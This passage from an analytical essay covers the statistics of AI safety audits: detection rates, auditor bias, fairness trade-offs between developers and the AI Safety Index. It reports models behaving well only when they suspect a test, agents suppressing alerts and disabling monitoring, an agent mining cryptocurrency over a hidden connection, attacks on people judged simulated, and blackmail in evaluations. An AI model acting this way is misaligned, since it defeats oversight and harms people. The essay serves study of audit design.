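A reader can interpret a pass fairly well without knowing the audit's false-alarm rate, so for passes, effort is better spent on estimating the detection rate. A flag is very hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate unless somebody can reproduce the defect.

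Auditors could measure their detection and false-alarm rates by examining a set of models, some with planted defects and some clean, without being told which are which. The set would need to be large. If a team found 14 of 20 planted defects and wrongly flagged two of 20 clean models, its detection rate could still be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and its false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 32%.

### Checking only part of the system

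Auditors with little time, such as SecureBio in its four days with Astra, have to leave parts of a system unexamined. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how quickly a pass loses its value when the audit budget stays the same and the thing being audited grows. The paper studies documents written by AI, but the same sampling arithmetic applies to AI models.

In their model, a reviewer picks b of a document's n claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. A reliable document has no false claims and always passes. An unreliable one has f false claims, and the probability that the reviewer misses them all is

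q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the prior probability that the document is reliable, the predictive value of a pass is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

For example, a reviewer might check five claims in a document that would contain two false claims if it were unreliable. The last column shows where B would stand if the audit of its release worked the same way.

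| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that pass | Predictive value of a pass, if half are reliable | B's updated probability after such a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10.0% |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 13.2% |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 14.9% |

With 80 claims, a pass is little better evidence than a coin toss, and the estimate for B has barely moved from its prior of 16.7%. Meanwhile, the share of documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%, so a reader who looked only at pass rates would think quality had improved. To keep the predictive value at 0.8 or above, the reviewer has to check five claims in a 10-claim document but 40 in an 80-claim document. The predictive value falls much less, from 0.82 to 0.76, if the number of errors grows with the document so that a fifth of the claims in an unreliable document are false. The dangerous case is a large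 system that works well almost everywhere but has one or two serious faults.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on sets of claims from two fact-checking collections, and the results matched it closely. This is unsurprising, because they drew the claims at random and used the collections' own labels as the judgments of a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes. An AI model also differs from a list of separate claims because a single defect may appear in many situations, which makes it easier to find than one false claim.

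Auditors of AI models also look where they expect trouble rather than testing at random, which helps only if they guess correctly. Petri's standard scenarios, for example, mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. In AuditBench, the agent with Petri's transcripts discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to mistaken users, up from 17 with ordinary chat. But it discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The transcripts had drawn its attention to some defects and away from others. A detection rate applies only to a particular kind of defect, so an audit that is excellent at finding sabotage may be poor at finding bad medical advice.

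### Safeguards on or off

Auditors can test a model alone or with its safeguards, as customers receive it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both results. Testing without safeguards estimates what could happen if somebody got around them or stole the model, while testing with them estimates how well they work. The paper compared seven systems in 2025 and found that most developers had published only one of the two results, and some had published neither.

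Bowen and colleagues illustrated the difference with four models that are now long out of date. They used two sets of questions covering the same chemistry, one harmless enough to get past the filters and the other reworded as requests from someone building a weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, so they would have looked about equal on a test of knowledge alone. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. On a test of refusals alone, o1 would have looked similar to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused about as reliably but answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so the harmless questions were only a substitute, and they call the exercise a proof of concept.

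Whether auditors should test with safeguards on or off depends on the defect. Suppose a failing release can explain how to make a nerve agent and will do so for anyone who gets past its filters. Auditors who leave the filters on and don't get past them will have a detection rate close to zero. If the defect is instead a filter that a simple trick defeats, auditors who switch the filters off cannot find it. When A's auditors tested with safeguards and B's without, the two passes are evidence about different defects, and a reader should not compare them until somebody has tested both releases in the same setting.

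### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. This is a practical problem, since Apollo Research found signs that GPT-5.5 suspected a test in 52% of samples.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, an audit's chance of detecting misbehaviour depends on how often the model suspects one. Suppose a failing release misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. Auditors make 100 runs. If the model suspects a test in 50 of them, 50 useful runs remain, and the auditors have only a 0.5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it suspects a test in 95, five useful runs remain and that chance is 59%. If it always suspects a test, the audit cannot detect the misbehaviour. Auditors can read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning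 it, so the number of runs with such signs is a minimum.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other developers.

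A model's suspicion that it is being tested should reduce a reader's confidence in a pass much more than in a flag. A developer could dismiss a flag by arguing that the model knew it was only a test, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. Their findings support this, because Mythos 5 had also assumed that real people were part of a test.

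### Models trained against similar tests

A release can also pass an audit because its developer trained it on problems like the auditors'. In AuditBench, training the models against one set of interrogations also made them confess less often when asked new questions. A developer can cause this without intending to deceive anyone. If it uses a test to find a fault, trains the model until the fault no longer appears, and then gives outside auditors the same test, they will find nothing, whether the training removed the fault or only its visible signs. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero on the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack therefore may not mean that the underlying fault is gone.

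*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple version of the problem, in which an auditor checks whether a program's yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, favour one group. The auditor has some idea of what an honest system's answers would look like. The paper proves that if a dishonest company knows what the auditor regards as plausible, it can always give answers that are both plausible and fair during the audit, and treat its real customers differently. The auditor's only protection is information the company lacks, such as a private set of cases with known answers.

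The equivalent for AI safety audits is a set of tests that the developer has never seen. If an auditor reuses published tests, the detection rate may be 70% when the tests are new and much lower a year later. The same published test can also be harder for a newcomer like C than for an established company that has had longer to study it.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

Two passes are much weaker evidence than they seem if both teams tend to miss the same defects. Suppose B's release passes the standard audit, which leaves a 6.3% chance that it is a failing release. Suppose also that a second team catches 70% of all failing releases, as the first team does, but only 35% of those the first team missed.

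| Per 1,000 releases from B | After one pass | After a second, independent pass | After a second pass with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing releases left | 50 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Sound releases left | 750 | 675 | 675 |
| Updated probability | 6.3% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this effect. If two reviewers each miss a defect with probability m, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

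m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each team misses a failing release with probability m = 0.3, two independent teams both miss 9% of failing releases. The two teams in the example both miss 19.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The correction that reduces correlated test runs to an effective number of independent ones also applies to auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and adding more auditors never raises the effective number above two.

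Ghanem and Al-Bander also borrow a model from safety engineering in which some faults lie in a common blind spot that every similar reviewer misses, while reviewers miss the other faults independently. The figures above imply that about 18% of B's failing releases are in the blind spot, so additional teams of the same kind will never find them. A third such team would catch only 8% of the failing releases that had passed twice, while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones, so its pass would be no evidence of soundness. A quite different team would be more useful as the second auditor, even with a detection rate of only 40%. If its misses were independent of the first team's, its pass would bring B to 4.3%.

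Correlations like this are common. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would explain. They also cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes. The risk is greatest when an AI model audits another from the same family, because both may have learned the same mistakes. People who use different methods share fewer blind spots with a model, but still tend to miss the same difficult cases.

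Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the overall grade. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but they chose the parameters themselves, so the figure shows how their model behaves and is not a measurement.

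### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a defect may leave it out of the report. Suppose B's auditors have the standard audit's rates, so they think they have found a defect in 70% of defective releases and 10% of sound ones, but they leave half of these findings out because they hope for another contract. They then report a defect in only 35% of defective releases and 5% of sound ones. If B's release passes, it has a 12% chance of being defective, about twice the 6.3% it would have if the auditors reported all their findings.

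The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there hired and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

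- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than the measurements would normally have cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

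The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are small particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was truly over the limit, they caught at most 12% of the violators. At least 56% of the plants that passed were over the limit, barely less than the 59% for all plants. The auditors also placed 73% of readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%, a difference that honest measurement could hardly have produced.

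Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference wasn't only because better audit firms joined the experiment. Plants with reformed audits also reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a plant.

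Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so their experiment did not measure how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to check than AI safety, because a second engineer can take the same reading at the same outlet. An AI auditor who overlooks a defect can always blame bad luck, which makes false reports harder to prove, so the incentives may matter even more.

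AI developers still mostly choose their own auditors, as OpenAI did for its embedded assessments. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many evaluators as small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Some staff may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Donations have provided some independent funding, but they are unpredictable and too small. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would then select and pay the assessors. That would be close to the central payment in Gujarat. Their article is an opinion piece from July 2025 and does not measure how far money biases AI audits today.

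If a second team re-examined a random fifth of the releases that had passed, readers would learn how often the first team had missed or left out something, and auditors would know that someone might check their work.

### What a common protocol equalises

Giving every developer identical tests might seem fairest, and Anthropic and OpenAI came close in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent led each model through more than 1,000 long simulated conversations, starting from the same 250 instructions. A judge model then scored the behaviour, usually without being told which model had produced it. Both companies relaxed some of their external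 filters for the exercise. The scenarios, scoring and safeguards were therefore much more alike than in two separate audits.

The detection rates were probably still unequal, partly because Anthropic had built and optimised the test software for its own models. OpenAI's models had to use tools through an unfamiliar text format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations. A model that makes such errors may fail to carry out a harmful plan and so look safer than it is. The software also did not preserve the models' private reasoning between turns, which may have particularly hurt o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's staff had designed some scenarios around faults they already knew of in Claude, so those scenarios were less suited to catching an OpenAI model with different faults.

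The agent and the judge in the main tests were also versions of Claude Opus 4, one of the models being tested. If they shared Claude's blind spots, they would have been more likely to miss Claude's defects than OpenAI's. This would bias the comparison in the opposite direction from the other problems, and the scores don't show which effect was larger.

In one set of scenarios, the researchers had to change the setting before they could include o3 and o4-mini. In the changed version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Bowman and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable with the other models' results. The ranking of the models also depended on the method. In much of the main comparison, o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models, but it showed no such advantage when a second auditing agent searched freely for problems without set scenarios.

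Bowman and colleagues don't claim precise comparisons between the two companies' models and say they are unsure how many problems their tests missed. Large differences are still informative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than Claude or o3 did, and clumsy tool use cannot easily explain this difference, because answering such requests takes no tools. The exchange therefore gives more reliable evidence about misuse than about sabotage, where success depends on using tools well.

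### What an audit report should state

Readers can estimate an audit's detection rate only if the auditors describe what they did and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary that covers who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues checked for this information in 20 reports by developers and outside groups from 2023 to 2025.

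| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 | Why it matters for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 | Shows which defects the audit could not have found |
| Assumptions | 12 | Shows how the tests relate to real use |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 | Affects whether they would recognise a defect |
| Access, computing resources and time | 7 | Limits how much they could examine |
| Auditors' background | 3 | Suggests possible biases and shared blind spots |
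| Selection, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 | Affects whether they would report what they found |
| When the results expire | 0 | Shows whether the audit still applies to the current system |

Even the three reports in the second-to-last row mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores, not with the auditors. The counts measure how much the reports disclosed, so a badly conducted audit could score well. Rules have done little to improve disclosure, since only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies required or recommended that auditors report their access and resources.

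To estimate a detection rate, a reader needs some further details that a general summary can easily omit:

- whether the safeguards were on, off or tested both ways;
- which parts of the system the auditors left out, and whether any tests ended early;
- how often the model showed signs of recognising a test;
- whether the developer had seen the tests or trained on similar ones;
- which AI models the auditors used, and whether they belong to the same family as the audited one;
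- how many planted defects the same team found with the same methods, and how many clean models it wrongly flagged.

Only the last item directly measures the two rates. The others help a reader judge whether that measurement applies to a given audit. If a team found 70% of planted defects with three weeks and full access, it probably found a smaller share of the defects at a company that gave it four days.

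When a report leaves all this out, it is best to try a wide range of detection rates. With detection rates from 20% to 80% and a 10% false alarm rate, the chance that a release is unsafe despite passing is 1.6% to 6.0% for A and 4.3% to 15.1% for B. These ranges overlap, so A's better record doesn't guarantee that its release is safer. A reader with good reason to think that both audits had the same detection rate can still conclude that A's release is safer, whatever that rate was.

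## Fair standards for developers with different records

B could call that conclusion unfair. Its new release went through the same audit as A's and passed, yet a reader who uses the pooled rates will put its chance of failing at 6.3% and A's at 2.3%. A has a complaint too. Only 33% of the releases that the audit flags at A are failing ones, compared with 58% at B, so a larger share of the flags against A are false alarms. The two companies have different ideas of fairness in mind, and a comparison could aim for any of these standards:

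- Same test: every developer faces the same tests and the same pass mark.
- Equal error rates: the audit has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate at every developer.
- Equal meaning: a flag implies the same probability of failure whoever built the release, and so does a pass.

Using the same test doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models suggest. Better test design can reduce that problem, but it can't remove the mathematical conflict between having equal error rates across developers and having a test result mean the same thing for each of them.

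### Why equal error rates and equal meaning conflict

Let p be a developer's prior failure rate, d the audit's detection rate, f its false-alarm rate and v the predictive value of a flag, which is the share of flagged releases that are failing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged release is sound are

(1 − v) / v = [(1 − p) × f] / [p × d]

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × d

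Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to prove the conflict. Suppose an audit has the same f, d and v at two developers, and that it catches some failing releases and raises some false alarms. Then p / (1 − p), and therefore the prior failure rate, must also be the same at both. If their prior failure rates differ, at least one of f, d and v must differ too. An audit with no false alarms is an exception, because every flag is correct at every developer. For passes, the corresponding exception is an audit that catches every failing release.

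If the detection rate stays at 70%, the false-alarm rate at A must be 1/14 × 5/7 × 70%, or about 3.6%, for a flag against A to be as likely to be correct as a flag against B.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failing share of flagged releases | Failing share of passed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, standard audit | 70% | 10% | 58% | 6.3% |
| A, standard audit | 70% | 10% | 33% | 2.3% |
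| A, flags adjusted to match B's | 70% | 3.6% | 58% | 2.2% |
| A, flags and passes adjusted to match B's | 7% | 0.4% | 58% | 6.3% |

Auditors can rarely cut false alarms that far without missing more failing releases. They could instead lower the value of B's flags to 33%, but only by wrongly flagging 28% of B's sound releases. The option in the last row of the table is worse still, because auditors would have to miss 93% of A's failing releases to give both results the same meaning at A as at B. That would make A's passing releases riskier without making B's safer.

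Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score whose high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

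The same arithmetic applies to AI developers, but the moral question is different because a developer's record, unlike a person's race, is largely the result of its own decisions.

Auditors could publish a probability instead of a flag or a pass, but this doesn't remove the conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that such scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the cases given a score of 30% turn out positive in each group. The second is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases do too.

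The conditions conflict for A and B. If the auditors publish the updated probabilities, A's releases get 2.3% or 33% and B's get 6.3% or 58%. These scores are calibrated if the pooled rates are right. But A's sound releases average 5.4% and B's average 11.5%, about twice as high, although they are equally sound. Failing releases average 24% at A and 43% at B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They do not recommend one condition over another. For safety audits, it seems sensible to ask auditors for equal error rates across developers, because error rates depend on how well the auditors test. Readers can then use Bayes' rule to combine an audit result with the developer's prior failure rate and work out what the result means for that developer.

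### Why outcome comparisons can mislead about bias

An audit can have the same error rates at two companies and still look biased. In this example, 58% of flagged releases are failing at B and only 33% at A, so the auditors could seem to flag A on weaker evidence. They could also seem lenient with B, because 6.3% of B's passing releases are failing, compared with 2.3% of A's. But a critic who looked only at how often the auditors raise a flag would see the opposite bias, because they flag 20% of B's releases and 14% of A's.

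Researchers who study discrimination know both methods well. A benchmark test compares how often decision-makers approve or reject members of each group. An outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares how the decisions turn out for each group. For example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy minority applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the outcome test as one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination, despite its known statistical flaws.

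Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use an example about police searches to explain the main flaw in outcome tests. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. An outcome test would suggest that the officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same threshold to everyone.

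This problem is called infra-marginality. Bias would show in the marginal cases, those right at the threshold, but a success rate averages all the cases above it, including those far above. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could result from bias against the first group or from bias against the second.

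The threshold test, an alternative to outcome tests, estimates each group's thresholds and spread of risk together. Researchers applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that outcome tests can mislead in practice as well as in theory. AI developers have had far too few audits for this method. A more practical check would be to give auditors the same models, some with planted defects and some clean, under different developers' names and see whether the auditors' error rates change.

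### The case for and against using records

The main argument for using a developer's record is accuracy. Suppose a hospital has to choose between A's and B's passing releases. If it ignores the records and chooses at random, it has a 4.3% chance of getting a failing release. If it uses the records, it chooses A's release and the chance is 2.3%. The patients who would suffer from a bad choice had no part in B's earlier failures and usually can't check the model themselves, so protecting them is a good reason to use the records.

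A developer also can't train a model to improve its past record, as it can to improve a score on a published test. It can hide past failures, though, so the most serious objection to using records is that doing so punishes disclosure. Suppose two developers each have three failing releases out of ten, but one publishes all three and the other only one. An analyst who pools the published records gets 16.7% for the open developer and 10% for the secretive one. After a standard pass, the estimates are 6.3% and 3.6%.

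California's lawsuit against OpenAI might well lead other developers' lawyers to advise them to publish less. The Associated Press reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Analysts can answer this objection by correcting each developer's failure count for the share of failures it discloses. If reviewers with access to the secretive developer's files find that it publishes a third of its failures, its estimate returns to 16.7%. Without such access, analysts can start from a worse prior for developers that publish little. Regulators can also require disclosure and impose smaller penalties for failures that a company reports itself. None of this works if no outsider can inspect the company's files, so the objection is still strong wherever disclosure is voluntary.

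Another objection is that a developer's record doesn't account for reform. B would need 20 sound releases in a row to bring its pooled rate down to the industry's 10%, and 45 to match A's 6.7%. If each release counts 80% as much as the one after it, B gets back to 10% after about eight sound releases, even if its three failures came just before them. But this weighting also limits how much a good record can help a developer. No record can count for more than five releases, so even a perfect one can't bring the pooled rate below 8%. Investigating the reform directly is usually better. If B's releases failed because managers skipped the final checks, an auditor can find out whether they still do.

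Records can also put new companies at a disadvantage. Pooling C with other newcomers instead of the whole industry raises its estimated chance of failure after passing an audit from 3.1% to 6.6%, slightly higher than B's, although none of C's own releases has failed. The higher figure may be the better forecast, but it should not count against C's conduct. A second independent pass would lower it to 2.3%, the same as A's after one pass. Paying for another audit is a burden for a small company, but a common fund could share the cost.

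Finally, B can argue that people should judge its release on its own merits, not on B's record. Of 1,000 releases from B, 833 are sound, and all of them look riskier because of the other 167. This objection has less force for releases than it would for people, who can deserve better than to be judged by a forecast about their group. B's managers also had some control over the earlier releases. The objection is still a good reason not to rely on the record alone when better evidence is available. Direct evidence can outweigh the record. For example, if B's release passes the deep audit, its chance of failure falls to 2.2%.

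### How courts treat past conduct

Rule 404 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using a person's earlier wrongs to argue that they have a bad character and therefore probably did wrong again. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that a bad record is relevant, but jurors may give it so much weight that the accused has no fair chance to answer the present charge. An auditor who knows developer B's record could also give it too much weight and read an ambiguous test result as a defect.

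The exceptions are at least as useful for comparing developers. Earlier acts can be evidence of something more specific than character, such as knowledge, a plan or the fact that an act was not an accident. Rule 406 also allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice to show that it acted in the same way on a particular occasion. By analogy, a habit of skipping final checks is better evidence about B's new release than a general reputation for carelessness. In product liability cases, courts often admit evidence of earlier accidents if the circumstances were similar enough.

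Some rules also address disclosure and reform. Under Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use repairs a company made after an accident to prove the company was at fault, but the repairs can be evidence for other purposes. One reason for the rule is to avoid discouraging companies from making their products safer. Rule 609 limits the use of criminal convictions to attack a witness's credibility, and the test becomes much stricter once more than ten years have passed since the conviction or the release from prison, whichever is later.

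Courts in England and Wales are more willing to admit a defendant's record. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, prosecutors can use earlier convictions to show a propensity to commit similar offences. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal warned that fewer convictions usually mean weaker evidence of propensity, and that a single conviction often doesn't show it. Statisticians would similarly warn that one failing release is usually weak evidence that a developer is prone to failures.

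Courts use records much more freely to predict what someone will do than to decide what someone did. Judges consider a defendant's past when they set bail or choose a sentence, and Chouldechova notes that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit risk scores in sentencing. Estimating whether B's release will fail is more like setting bail, while reporting that auditors found a defect in it is more like reaching a verdict and should depend on what they found in the release.

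The comparison with criminal courts has limits. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free to protect innocent people from punishment. A regulator deciding whether to delay a product doesn't have to strike the same balance, since a delay is much less severe than prison and a failing release can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### Reporting the audit and the record separately

A good compromise is to report the audit's likelihood ratio first, then two updated probabilities, one from a prior shared by all developers and one from each developer's own prior. With a shared prior of 10%, any developer that passes the standard audit has a 3.6% chance of failure, and any developer it flags has a 44% chance. The table also includes the unequal audits from earlier, in which A had a shallow audit and B a deep one.

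| Release that passed | Likelihood ratio of the pass | Updated probability, common 10% prior | Updated probability, developer's own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard audit | 1/3 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| B, standard audit | 1/3 | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| C, standard audit | 1/3 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| A, shallow audit | 2/3 | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| B, deep audit | 1/9 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Using a common prior isolates what the audit contributed, so the three standard passes get the same figure. The last two rows show a difference between the audits that a reader could not see if both were reported simply as "pass". Changing the prior from 10% would change the size of these figures but never their order. All three standard passes would give 1.7% with a common prior of 5%, and 7.7% with a common prior of 20%.

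But the common prior hides the differences between the developers' records. The 3.6% is more than 1.5 times A's own figure and only slightly more than half of B's. Someone who sees only the common-prior column could conclude that the three releases are equally safe, and B would have a strong incentive to quote it in its marketing. The column based on each developer's own prior corrects this, but it depends on judgements about incident counts, reference classes and pooling that B may dispute.

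Readers who disagree with a prior can replace it. They convert the common-prior figure to odds, divide by the common prior odds and multiply by the odds they prefer. For B after a standard pass, this gives odds of 1/27 ÷ 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/15, or a probability of 6.3%. They can skip the division by using the published likelihood ratio.

Dividing the work would also help. Auditors could estimate the likelihood ratio, and a regulator or statistician could use one method to set and publish priors for all developers. Test designers may need to know B's record to look for its old faults, but the people who judge the results could work without knowing who built the model. This would reduce the risk of counting the record twice, once in the audit and again in the prior.

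### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a prominent comparison, combines records, practices and test results in a single grade for each of nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action against extreme risks from AI. In its own summary, it says the Index should make safety practices comparable and put reputational pressure on companies.

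| Domain | Indicators | What it mostly covers | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, safeguards, incidents and military use | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing risk | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research on extreme risks | D+ |
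| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation | B+ |

Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where 4.3 is an A+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. OpenAI's grade is a C in the report's tables but a C+ in its text. The C fits the grading scale better, since a C+ starts at 2.3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

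Most of the Index is about practices and policies. Only one of its 37 indicators, new in this edition, directly covers a company's safety incidents and its response to them. Four others are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If every indicator in a domain had equal weight, the incident record would account for about 2% of the overall grade and the benchmarks for about 7%. But the experts could set their own weights within each domain, so nobody can calculate the real shares. Their comments suggest that incidents counted for more than 2%, because reported harms lowered the grades of companies with good benchmark scores.

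A reader therefore can't separate a company's record from its test results in the Current Harms grade. The incidents also can't be turned into failure rates, because they have no common unit or exposure. The entry for xAI cites an estimate that its chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. DeepSeek's entry includes an unsecured database with more than a million records, and Mistral's describes hackers stealing 450 collections of code and data. Google's includes lawsuits over chatbots made by Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company that ran its own models.

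The Index's reviewers handled at least one self-reported incident fairly. Researchers working on Alibaba's ROME agent disclosed in a paper that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The incident went on Alibaba's record, but the reviewers credited the company for handling it properly. Grading the response as well as the incident is a reasonable way to avoid punishing disclosure, provided readers can see both judgements.

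Companies that disclose little may lose marks for it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and finished in the bottom four places. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that official company reports are true. Reviewers also disagreed about how to judge companies with no known whistleblowing cases. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had come to light.

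Mistral objected to the method itself, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and equip with their own safety controls. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, responded in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that his organisation had contacted Mistral many times but had not received an answer to the survey.

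Mistral's criticism of testing the model alone is fair, because such tests leave out controls that its customers add. But this omission does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Z.ai also releases open models, and it came fifth, ahead of xAI. The institute grades every company on the same scale, which meets the same-test standard, but that doesn't show that its indicators are equally informative about open and closed models.

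The choice of experts is also open to criticism. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A different panel might have given less weight to extreme risks, though that doesn't make these grades wrong. Readers can't see how far the seven experts disagreed, because their individual grades are confidential. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, 0.88 to 0.87, is surely too small to mean anything.

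The companies' public replies to the previous edition do little to settle these questions. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it tests its models rigorously, including with independent experts. xAI replied to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response.

Nobody yet knows whether a better grade in the Index predicts fewer failures. The 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so researchers could compare its grades with what happened afterwards. They would need to account for differences in how exposed developers are to failures and how much they disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI got the two highest grades, yet their models were behind most of the hacking incidents made public that summer, perhaps because the two companies run more capable agents or report more of what goes wrong.

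## Setting audit depth and release thresholds by record

A probability of failure does not settle whether a developer should release a model, because the decision also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let K be the cost of withholding a sound release, including lost revenue and the benefits its users miss, and L the cost of releasing a failing one. If p is the updated probability that the release is a failing one, releasing it costs p × L on average and withholding it costs (1 − p) × K. Releasing is cheaper when

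p × L < (1 − p) × K

or, rearranged,

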